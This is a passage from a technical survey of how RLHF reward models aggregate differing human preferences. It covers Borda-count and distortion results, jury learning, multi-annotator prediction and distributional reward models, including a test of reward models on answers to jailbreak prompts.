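The proof rests on a property of the Bradley-Terry fit. If the model predicts too few wins for response A, raising A's score reduces the total penalty, so fitting stops only when predicted and actual wins match:

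Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(C) − r(A))) = Σ (share of raters who prefer A to C)

Both sums run over every other response C. Suppose A has a higher score than B. The formula then gives A a better chance than B of beating any other response, and a better than even chance of beating B. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more actual wins. If the scores are equal, so are the wins. The scores and the Borda counts therefore rank the responses in the same order.

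The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Real reward models have to generalise across prompts, so they probably follow the Borda count only roughly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues proved the equivalent result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

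### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the aid information and 20% gain 20 units (the numbers are invented). Showing it produces an average gain of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But if all users pick the answer that suits them, 80% of them choose the answer without the aid information, and the fitted reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

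With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, ideal training would then divide the odds of mentioning the grant by exp(1.39/0.1), or about a million, so a chatbot that used to mention it in half of the relevant answers would almost never mention it.

The 20-unit gain did not affect the fit. If low-income students gained only 3 units, showing the information would produce an average loss of 0.2, but the company would still see an 80–20 split. No method that uses only the split can give the right answer in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar pair of cases to prove that comparisons alone cannot always recover the ranking by average utility (the average benefit to users), even with unlimited data.

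Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some indication of how much they care. The table's figures come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each group of users separately and then pooling their choices.

| How users choose | Share choosing the aid information | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Always the answer that suits them | 20% | −1.39 |
| Bradley-Terry, benefits of −1 and 20 | 42% | −0.34 |
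| Bradley-Terry, benefits a tenth as large | 56% | +0.23 |

In the last row, the well-off users hardly care and choose almost at random, while low-income students still choose the aid information 88% of the time. The reward model then gets the right answer, but partly by luck. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can always learn the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons, even when each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or another continuous rule.

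*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the noise doesn't help enough. If 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by 3 units or more, the reward model favours the option however strong the opposition becomes. The 30% still count as 30% of the votes but get no extra influence for caring more, so the paper's claim that standard fitting ignores the people who care most seems too strong.

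There are also reasons to limit the influence of strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Calculating average utility also requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and there is no agreed way to measure either. The college example is persuasive because most readers will accept that affording college matters more than skipping a paragraph. In many disputes about offensive jokes, it isn't obvious how to weigh one side's gain against the other's loss.

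### Borda count against majority rule

The college example might suggest that a reward model simply follows the majority. It does when there are only two responses, but not always when there are more. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three responses, in which each rater always picks the one with the higher utility:

| Response | Utility to 60% of raters | To another 30% | To the last 10% | Average utility | Comparisons won |
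|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B. But the reward model scores B highest, because 90% of raters prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. Without C, which hardly anyone wants, the model would score A above B.

A developer could instead apply a rule such as Copeland's to the same comparisons. Copeland's rule counts how many other responses each one beats by a majority, and it would choose A. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that knowing what share of raters prefers each response in every pair is enough to apply this rule.

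The Borda result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two groups disagree about two responses, and raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. They also estimated political groups' preferences from Pew Research Center surveys. On 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), they could change the Borda ranking of the options by changing how often each option appeared, and on 136 of those the top option changed. Collecting more ratings with the same mix of responses would not remove this dependence.

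DPO can also favour compromises. In another of their examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, an equally large group strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but DPO narrowly favours medium ones, which win about 50.3% of their comparisons. Some developers might be happy with that outcome, because nobody gets a length they like far less than the others.

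### When the scores do follow average utility

The Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every response. Specifically, Siththaranjan and colleagues require people's deviations from a response's average utility to be independent across responses and to have the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Ordinary slips of judgement could meet these conditions. The college example doesn't, because opinions about the aid information vary widely and opinions about the alternative answer may not vary as much.

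Aouad and colleagues studied a different condition called symmetry, in which for everyone who values a response more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. Under this condition, the majority comparing two responses prefers the one with the higher average utility, but a standard reward model can still rank responses wrongly. Their sign estimator fixes this by using a training penalty that depends only on how many choices the scores put in the right order, regardless of the size of the score gaps. In simulations with AI personas based on real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

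The simulations didn't impose symmetry, so the method may be useful even without it. It would not help in the college example, where many people lose a little and a few gain a lot. The needs of small groups may often follow this pattern. If so, the method would be least reliable for the people a developer is most worried about neglecting.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss as a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get half the benefit they might have had.

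In their analysis, every utility lies between 0 and 1. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number k that sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

RLHF without a drift penalty has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

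| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Decisive raters make the problem worse because it is harder to tell from their choices how much they care. An example with k = 5 shows where the lower limit comes from. Five percent of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95% value the special response at 0 and every other response at about 0.021. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the special response can't be identified from the data, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others.

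Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring responses. When k is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, which is about twice the minimum.

When training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Suppose raters mostly compare two responses with a popular third one that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between the first two. The drift limit then prevents the model from learning to give the third response, so training has to choose between the first two, whose relative scores are the least reliable. The distortion can be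 unlimited if the two responses in a pair aren't chosen independently. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the problem is when the compared responses come from the starting model.

These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the loss directly from held-out ratings. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. A version that was given users' groups and could answer each group differently reduced this to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that their method achieves the optimal bound for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. However, coffee is an easy test, and the method needs data on each user's group memberships when deployed.

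### What rater identity adds

The impossibility results apply to anonymous comparisons, so recording who made each choice can help. Shirali and colleagues found that even knowing only that two choices came from the same person is useful. Developers can use these links to estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct DPO for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained model away from compromises and toward the responses with the highest average utility.

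If every type of rater judges every pair of answers, a developer can in theory recover their average preference exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works without erasing minorities because raters who care strongly almost never choose the answer they like less, while raters who care little sometimes do.

In the college example, suppose each panel has four well-off users and one low-income student, who choose independently by the Bradley-Terry formula. About 0.5% of panels would unanimously choose the aid information. Fewer than one in a billion would unanimously reject it, because the student would almost never reject it. Almost all unanimous panels would therefore favour showing the information, as the average does.

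The method requires the developer to discard 99.5% of the panels. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of rater, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the language model directly on the choices and reliably finds the average. The method also depends on very rare events. If the student clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, unanimous rejections would rise to about 0.3% of panels, and the evidence would look much weaker than it should.

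Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium text. Reward models trained this way agreed with the average preference on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For models trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they kept sampling choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so their method used more judgements than the standard one. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

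### Following a randomly drawn rater

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler description of what anonymous RLHF does. The paper assumes linear utilities, meaning that everyone values a response by adding up the same features, such as length or formality, but with personal weights. It also assumes that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training.

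Under these assumptions, they proved that RLHF on anonymous ratings has the same effect on each person's total welfare as a lottery. For each choice between two answers, the lottery draws one of the raters who judge that choice and follows that rater's decision. The proof resembles that of the Borda theorem. Fitting the model makes its predictions match raters' choices on average for every feature. Since welfare depends only on those features, the totals are equal. The model can still differ from the lottery on any single choice, as long as the differences cancel out.

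The lottery makes rater-pool bias easy to see, because a group that supplies 5% of the ratings on every choice decides 5% of the time. The lottery can also lose much of the possible welfare gain. In the college example, it shows the aid information 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.64 instead of the possible 3.2.

Even that 20% depends on how the developer trains the model. The proof applies to a model that picks answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. In the college example, RLHF does this if the drift penalty has strength 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With a strength of 0.1, the model almost never gives the aid information, so low-income students lose nearly all of their 20% chance of getting it.

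Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. Simulated RLHF left some raters worse off than if the model had chosen answers at random. Maximising average welfare also left some worse off than random choice, so recovering the average would not protect everyone. They then studied models with a minimum level of welfare for each person.

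### Why raters might misreport their preferences

A rater who understands the Borda count may be able to get a better result by lying. In the example with responses A, B and C, B wins even though 60% of raters like A best. Those raters honestly say that B is better than C, but if slightly more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer C to B, B would win less than 60% of its comparisons and A would come first. One person among thousands can't do much this way, but an organised group might, particularly if a company trains on feedback from its users.

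Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about the deterministic limit, in which raters always choose the answer they prefer. In that case, anonymous RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. Voting for an answer only makes the model more likely to give it, so a rater who votes for the worse answer makes their own outcome worse.

When choices are noisy, raters can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. A rater who mildly prefers an answer might honestly choose it 73% of the time, but would do better by choosing it every time. The difference from the strategyproof case, where no rater gains by misreporting, shrinks quickly as raters become more decisive.

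The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the model chooses a response. The Borda example assumes that training pushes the model toward the single highest-scoring response, so a lie about B and C can change the winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two answers roughly in proportion to their support, so a lie can't decide the whole outcome. A developer who uses a weak drift penalty to get the highest possible scores is closer to the Borda case and shouldn't rely on the strategyproof result.

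## Predicting each rater's judgement: multi-annotator models and jury learning

A single reward model combines raters' views during training, so the developer can't later see who disagreed or give some views more weight. A multi-annotator model predicts each rater's label, and the developer combines the predictions afterwards. Most of these models predict labels for single texts, such as toxicity ratings, rather than choices between chatbot answers.

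### One output per rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested the kind of multi-annotator model described earlier, with a shared language model (here BERT, a small one) and a separate output layer for each rater. Training adjusts each rater's layer using only the posts that rater labelled, but adjusts BERT using everyone's labels, so each prediction also benefits from posts the rater never saw.

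The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A group of 18 people had labelled them as hate speech or not, with about three people labelling each post and the average rater labelling about 4,800. To compare their design with ordinary training on majority labels, Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the 18 predictions. The F1 score below is higher when a model catches more hateful posts and flags fewer harmless ones, with a maximum of 100.

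| Model | F1 on majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared BERT, one output layer per rater | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Training a separate model for each rater gave the worst results, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts to train a whole model. Sharing BERT across raters solved that problem and took only two minutes longer than ordinary training.

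The predictions also help to identify contentious posts. Davani and colleagues found that variation among the 18 predictions matched real raters' disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. The variation averaged about what one dissenter in 18 would produce when the majority prediction was right, and closer to what four would produce when it was wrong. A moderation team could therefore send posts with split predictions to human reviewers. This wouldn't catch every error, because the predictions all rely on one language model and can share its mistakes. Everyone who rated the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44% of the predictions were that it was hateful.

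The design needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, labelled by 82 raters, it beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. Keeping only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels raised that to four, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Davani and colleagues also warn that a developer who reweights the outputs to predict the majority label better may end up ignoring the raters who often dissent, which would marginalise them even more than a majority vote does.

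They suggested grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried this on sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets, mostly in African languages. They measured how often each pair of raters agreed on texts both had labelled, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the raters into three or five groups. One output per group scored better than one per rater on 11 of the 15 datasets with enough raters to group.

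The size of these gains is hard to trust. On tweets in Mozambican Portuguese, the model trained on majority labels scored 26.5, exactly the score a model would get by calling every tweet neutral. Some of the comparison models may have failed to train. Belay and colleagues also scored everything against majority labels, so we can't tell from the results whether grouping preserved minority views.

### How jury learning works

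Giving each rater a separate output layer becomes impractical with thousands of raters who each label a few texts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes the usual alternative. The model learns an embedding, a list of numbers, to represent each rater, and all raters share one output layer.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a model and added a way to choose whose predictions count. They borrowed the design from recommender systems, which predict how a particular customer would rate a particular film. A film usually has ratings from other customers, but a new comment has none, so the prediction has to rely on the comment's text. The method works as follows:

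1. A language model trained on tweets, BERTweet, converts the comment into a text embedding.
2. The system looks up an embedding for the rater and one for each of the rater's recorded traits, such as race, gender or politics. The trait embeddings draw on ratings from everyone with that trait, while the rater's own embedding captures how that person differs from those groups.
3. A recommender network combines all the embeddings and predicts the rater's score for the comment. Some of its layers multiply features together, which lets it learn that someone is strict about religious insults but relaxed about swearing, for example.
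4. The developer allots seats on a jury, normally 12, by trait or combination of traits. A seat might go to any woman, or specifically to a Black woman with liberal views.
5. The system randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and takes the mean. It repeats this for 100 juries and uses the median of the 100 means as the final score.

The median limits the influence of a few unusual juries or badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most jurors in the same direction.

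Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if the jury's score is above 1, and that the average predicted score is 0.7 in group A and 1.6 in group B. With eight seats for group A and four for group B, the expected score is

(8 × 0.7 + 4 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.00

so the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat from A to B gives

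(7 × 0.7 + 5 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.075

and the comment becomes toxic.

The second jury is what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict. If p is the current number of seats for each group, p* the new number and s the group's predicted score, the system finds the p* that minimises

Σ (p − p*)²

while keeping 12 seats in total and putting Σ p*s / 12 on the other side of the threshold. Here a single seat is enough, which warns the developer that the verdict depends heavily on the jury's composition.

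The verdict also depends on which members of each group the system draws. If predicted scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the means of 12-person juries will have a standard deviation of about 0.23. About half of the juries with eight A seats would then call the comment toxic, compared with about 63% of those with seven. The system reports this share along with the verdict, so a developer can see that the "toxic" verdict is narrow.

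A developer can also make the jury's composition depend on the comment. In one example of a conditional jury, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". Gordon and colleagues suggest that developers could assign these seats using topic-detection software instead of hashtags.

### How well it predicts individual raters

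Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 comments that were not in its training data. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rater's predicted and actual scores. An ordinary classifier, which gives every rater the same prediction, had an error of 0.90. A version of jury learning given raters' traits but not their identities had an error of 0.81, and the full version 0.61.

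Most of the improvement therefore came from identifying the individual rater. This fits the earlier finding about the ecological fallacy, that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Gordon and colleagues did not test a version that included raters' identities but not their traits, so the traits may have added nothing to the full version.

Errors also became more equal across groups:

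| Raters | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The gap between Black and Asian raters shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. This is the best evidence that modelling individuals helps people whom an ordinary classifier represents badly. The table doesn't show why the ordinary classifier did so badly for Black raters. They may have rated comments differently from other people on average, or disagreed more among themselves.

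Predictions for whole juries were more accurate. Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments with ten raters each and compared each comment's mean predicted score with its mean actual score. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. If the errors for individual jurors were independent and centred on zero, averaging ten of them would reduce the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The higher error of 0.27 suggests that jurors' errors partly go in the same direction, and drawing more juries can't fix this shared error.

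### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to see what juries people would choose. Each moderator looked at sample comments from an imaginary platform and filled a jury's 12 seats by race, gender and politics. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two because their creators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

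The original dataset's raters were 74% White. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members, about nine of 12 seats, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

On average, these juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts. The reversals were mostly on contentious comments. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37% for the others.

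The 14% probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. The ordinary classifier and jury learning are different models, and they would disagree about some comments even if the jury had the same mix of people as the original dataset. Gordon and colleagues did not report how many verdicts such a jury would have reversed, so we cannot tell how many reversals came from the moderators' choices and how many from the change of model.

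### Successors that read a rater's past labels

Some later systems keep jury learning's basic design. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, a 2025 paper, combines text, rater and trait embeddings, but sends each combination through only a few specialised parts of the network. Other systems prompt a large language model with examples of a rater's past labels.

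Learning With Disagreements, a public competition, compared several of these approaches in 2025. An earlier round, in 2023, had scored systems on majority labels and on the overall split between raters. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a model of individual raters that failed to beat a simpler model on those measures, and argues that they were the wrong ones for judging whether a system captures different people's views. The 2025 round added a task in which systems had to predict each rater's own label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results for four datasets:

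- Irony: 506 people judged replies on social media in nine languages.
- Sarcasm: 872 people rated responses on a six-point scale.
- Paraphrase: four people rated how closely pairs of questions matched in meaning.
- Inference: the four raters of *VariErr NLI* judged whether one sentence followed from another.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) won overall with Opt-ICL, a system built on a language model with 12 billion parameters and described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets, many with varied human judgements, and then on the competition's data. To predict a rater's label, they gave it the rater's traits and as many of that person's past labels as would fit, usually 16 to 35. They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The figures for irony and inference are error rates, while those for sarcasm and paraphrase are average distances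 from the rater's answer as a share of the scale.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Opt-ICL without traits | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Opt-ICL with one past label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

Removing the traits made almost no difference, while removing all but one of the past labels made every score worse. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), also relied on past labels. It prompted language models with examples of each rater's earlier choices. Traits seem to help smaller models more. One team improved a RoBERTa model, which is similar to BERT, by adding raters' nationality and ethnicity.

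Irony was still hard to predict. Even the winning team got 29% of the labels wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The results for paraphrase and inference seem more impressive, but each of those datasets had only 50 test items and four raters, who had each supplied hundreds of labels. The sarcasm result is more encouraging for ordinary datasets because each of those raters had supplied only about 29 training labels.

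### Raters the model has never seen

Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for raters who were absent from the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans from five datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's traits, an ID number, or both.

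For raters who appeared in training, adding their traits (age, gender, race and education) improved predictions a little, and adding their ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID number alone. For new raters, none of these inputs did noticeably better than the text alone. The model can't use a new rater's ID number, but the traits should have helped if it had learned how they affect ratings.

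Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by showing that traits helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits nobody else shared. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Traits did not consistently help with raters who had common combinations. This result may not hold everywhere. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone.

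Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about traits. They used a hate speech dataset and part of the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used. Their method converts a rater's full set of traits into an embedding. Training moves two raters' embeddings closer together when the raters gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed.

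On the toxicity data, this approach had an F1 score of 0.645 (out of 1), compared with 0.543 for a model with one output per rater and 0.486 for a model trained on majority labels. The low score for one output per rater is understandable, since most raters had supplied only about 20 labels.

This doesn't settle whether traits help predict new raters' judgements. Zhang and Çöltekin kept test texts out of training, but not test raters. By their counts, all but one of the hate speech test raters and about two thirds of the toxicity test raters also appeared in training. With at least six traits per person, many combinations could have acted as rater IDs. Their method's advantage also shrank when they used RoBERTa to process the text. It then scored 0.645 on toxicity, against 0.613 for the model trained on majority labels, and the two were nearly equal on hate speech.

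Jury learning draws every juror from the training data, so it doesn't need to predict how new raters would judge. But a developer can't assume that those jurors represent people outside the dataset. A seat for "a Black woman" goes to one of the Black women who rated the original comments, and predicting those women's ratings accurately is no evidence that other Black women would agree with them. To add someone to the pool, a developer should collect a few dozen labels from that person instead of relying on a demographic profile.

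### Small groups

Groups with few raters are a problem for jury learning because moderators may want to give them many seats. The moderators in the study increased the share of non-binary jurors more than that of any other gender, although the dataset had few non-binary raters. The system does not fill seats when too few raters fit the description, and the researchers dropped about 4% of the requested juror descriptions for this reason. Even when there are enough raters, 100 juries drawn from 50 people still reflect the views of only 50 people, and the juries may agree closely just because they share many members.

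Accuracy for a small group is also hard to measure. Zhang and Çöltekin's method scored 0.685 for non-binary raters on toxicity, higher than for women or men, but that score came from only 86 ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin warn against reading much into it, since those raters may have received unusually easy comments. They add that random assignment gives a group few comments that target its own members, and they recommend having everyone rate a shared set of disputed items. Without a shared set, a model could predict a group's ratings well on ordinary comments but fail on the comments that matter most to that group.

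Modeling a few people in detail also raises privacy concerns. Jury learning's interface shows each juror's traits and past ratings, and its model predicts how jurors would react to comments they never agreed to judge. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters that someone could recover their private traits from the model.

### What better prediction does not show

A model can predict every group's judgements equally well even if one group has no influence over the result. Xu and Jurgens found that research on these models mostly reports how well they work for different groups, without defining a fair result. Lower error for Black raters lets a developer use their views, but an all-White jury would exclude those predictions however accurate they were.

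In the 12-seat example, the predicted scores for groups A and B were the same for both juries, and a difference of one seat changed the verdict. Better predictions would make those scores more reliable, but they can't determine whether group B should have four seats or five. Gordon and colleagues leave that decision to whoever composes the jury.

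## Predicting a distribution of scores for each response

Jury learning requires a record of who gave each rating, and it works best with a few dozen ratings from each person. Many datasets have neither. A developer can still preserve some of the disagreement by training a model to predict how widely people's judgements of a response vary, without tracking who made each judgement.

### Soft labels

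The simplest way to do this is with soft labels. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, the classifier's target is 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic" instead of simply "toxic". Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the raters' shares p and the model's predicted probabilities q, summed over the possible labels:

−Σ p · ln(q)

For this comment, the penalty is 0.67 if the model predicts a 60% chance of "toxic" and 1.85 if it predicts 99%. With a majority label, the penalties would be 0.51 and 0.01, so training would push the prediction toward 100%.

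*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on sentence inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft labels raised accuracy on inference from 52% to 55% but did not change it significantly on the other two. They also brought the model's predictions closer to the actual split among raters. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but in its own results only the images improved that much, while politeness improved by 16% and inference by 13%. Some improvement was bound to appear, because soft-label training minimises the same distance that the test measured.

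A developer can skip calculating the shares and instead train on one rater's label for each item, picked at random again on every pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this minimises the same penalty on average. It may work better when there are few raters. With five labels per image, the prediction error was 0.560 for random picks and 0.586 for soft labels, while the two methods did about equally well with all the available labels. Five raters give a poor estimate of the true shares. If a population is evenly divided, five random people will split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. The evidence is thin because it comes from one set of images and five training runs per setting.

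*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends predicting the full distribution of ratings, even for developers who only want to know which items divide people, because a model trained to predict only the variance can fit noise.

Comparisons can have soft labels too, such as "60% preferred A". But a Bradley-Terry model can express a split only as a smaller gap between the two scores, whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Standard reward models gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs raters agreed on, even when trained on every rater's choice. Models that predicted a distribution of scores for each response were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

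### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result, also proposed distributional preference learning, an early distributional reward model with two versions.

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve exceeds one from B's:

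P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. As with the Bradley-Terry model, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's choice.

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, and B has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. The distance is 0.5 / √4.04, or about 0.25, so A wins about 60% of the time. The penalty is 0.51 when a rater picks A and 0.91 when a rater picks B.

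A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show two camps. The categorical version instead gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. The penalty when a rater prefers A to B is

−ln Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) · p(uⱼ | B) · w

where w is 1 if the score uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. If half of A's probability sits at the lowest score and half at the highest, and all of B's sits in between, the model predicts an even split.

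A developer can then use risk-averse optimisation, which favours the response with the best low quantile rather than the best average. One such quantile is the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. For a bell curve, this 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. It is about −3.7 for A and 0.03 for B, so the developer would choose B, although A has the higher mean and most raters prefer A.

The predicted distributions also give a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

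r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

An r² of 1 means the text of a response fully determines its score. A lower value means hidden context accounts for more of the variation. If A and B were the whole dataset, the variance of the means would be 0.06 and the average variance within responses 2.02, giving an r² of 0.03.

### The test on helpful and harmless answers

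In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others, and the hidden context was which of these two criteria they had used.

At first the models could predict the purpose from the prompt, because the harmlessness data was mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose. GPT-3.5's labels for the original purpose matched those of the human raters 63% of the time.

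For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest on the combined data. But a single r² is hard to interpret, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other. Developers can use r² to compare datasets under one version of the method, but no particular value is a warning on its own.

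The researchers then tested models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, a model gave the higher score to the answer raters had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
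|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred the unsafe answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. One prompt asked which tools would cut down a stop sign. An answer that lists them is both helpful and harmful, so its predicted scores are widely spread and its score at a low quantile is poor.

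Predicting a distribution helped only when the scoring was risk-averse. When answers were compared by their mean predicted scores, both distributional models ranked unsafe answers higher more often than the standard model did. Even with risk-averse scoring, the mean-and-variance model's benefit was small enough to be chance.

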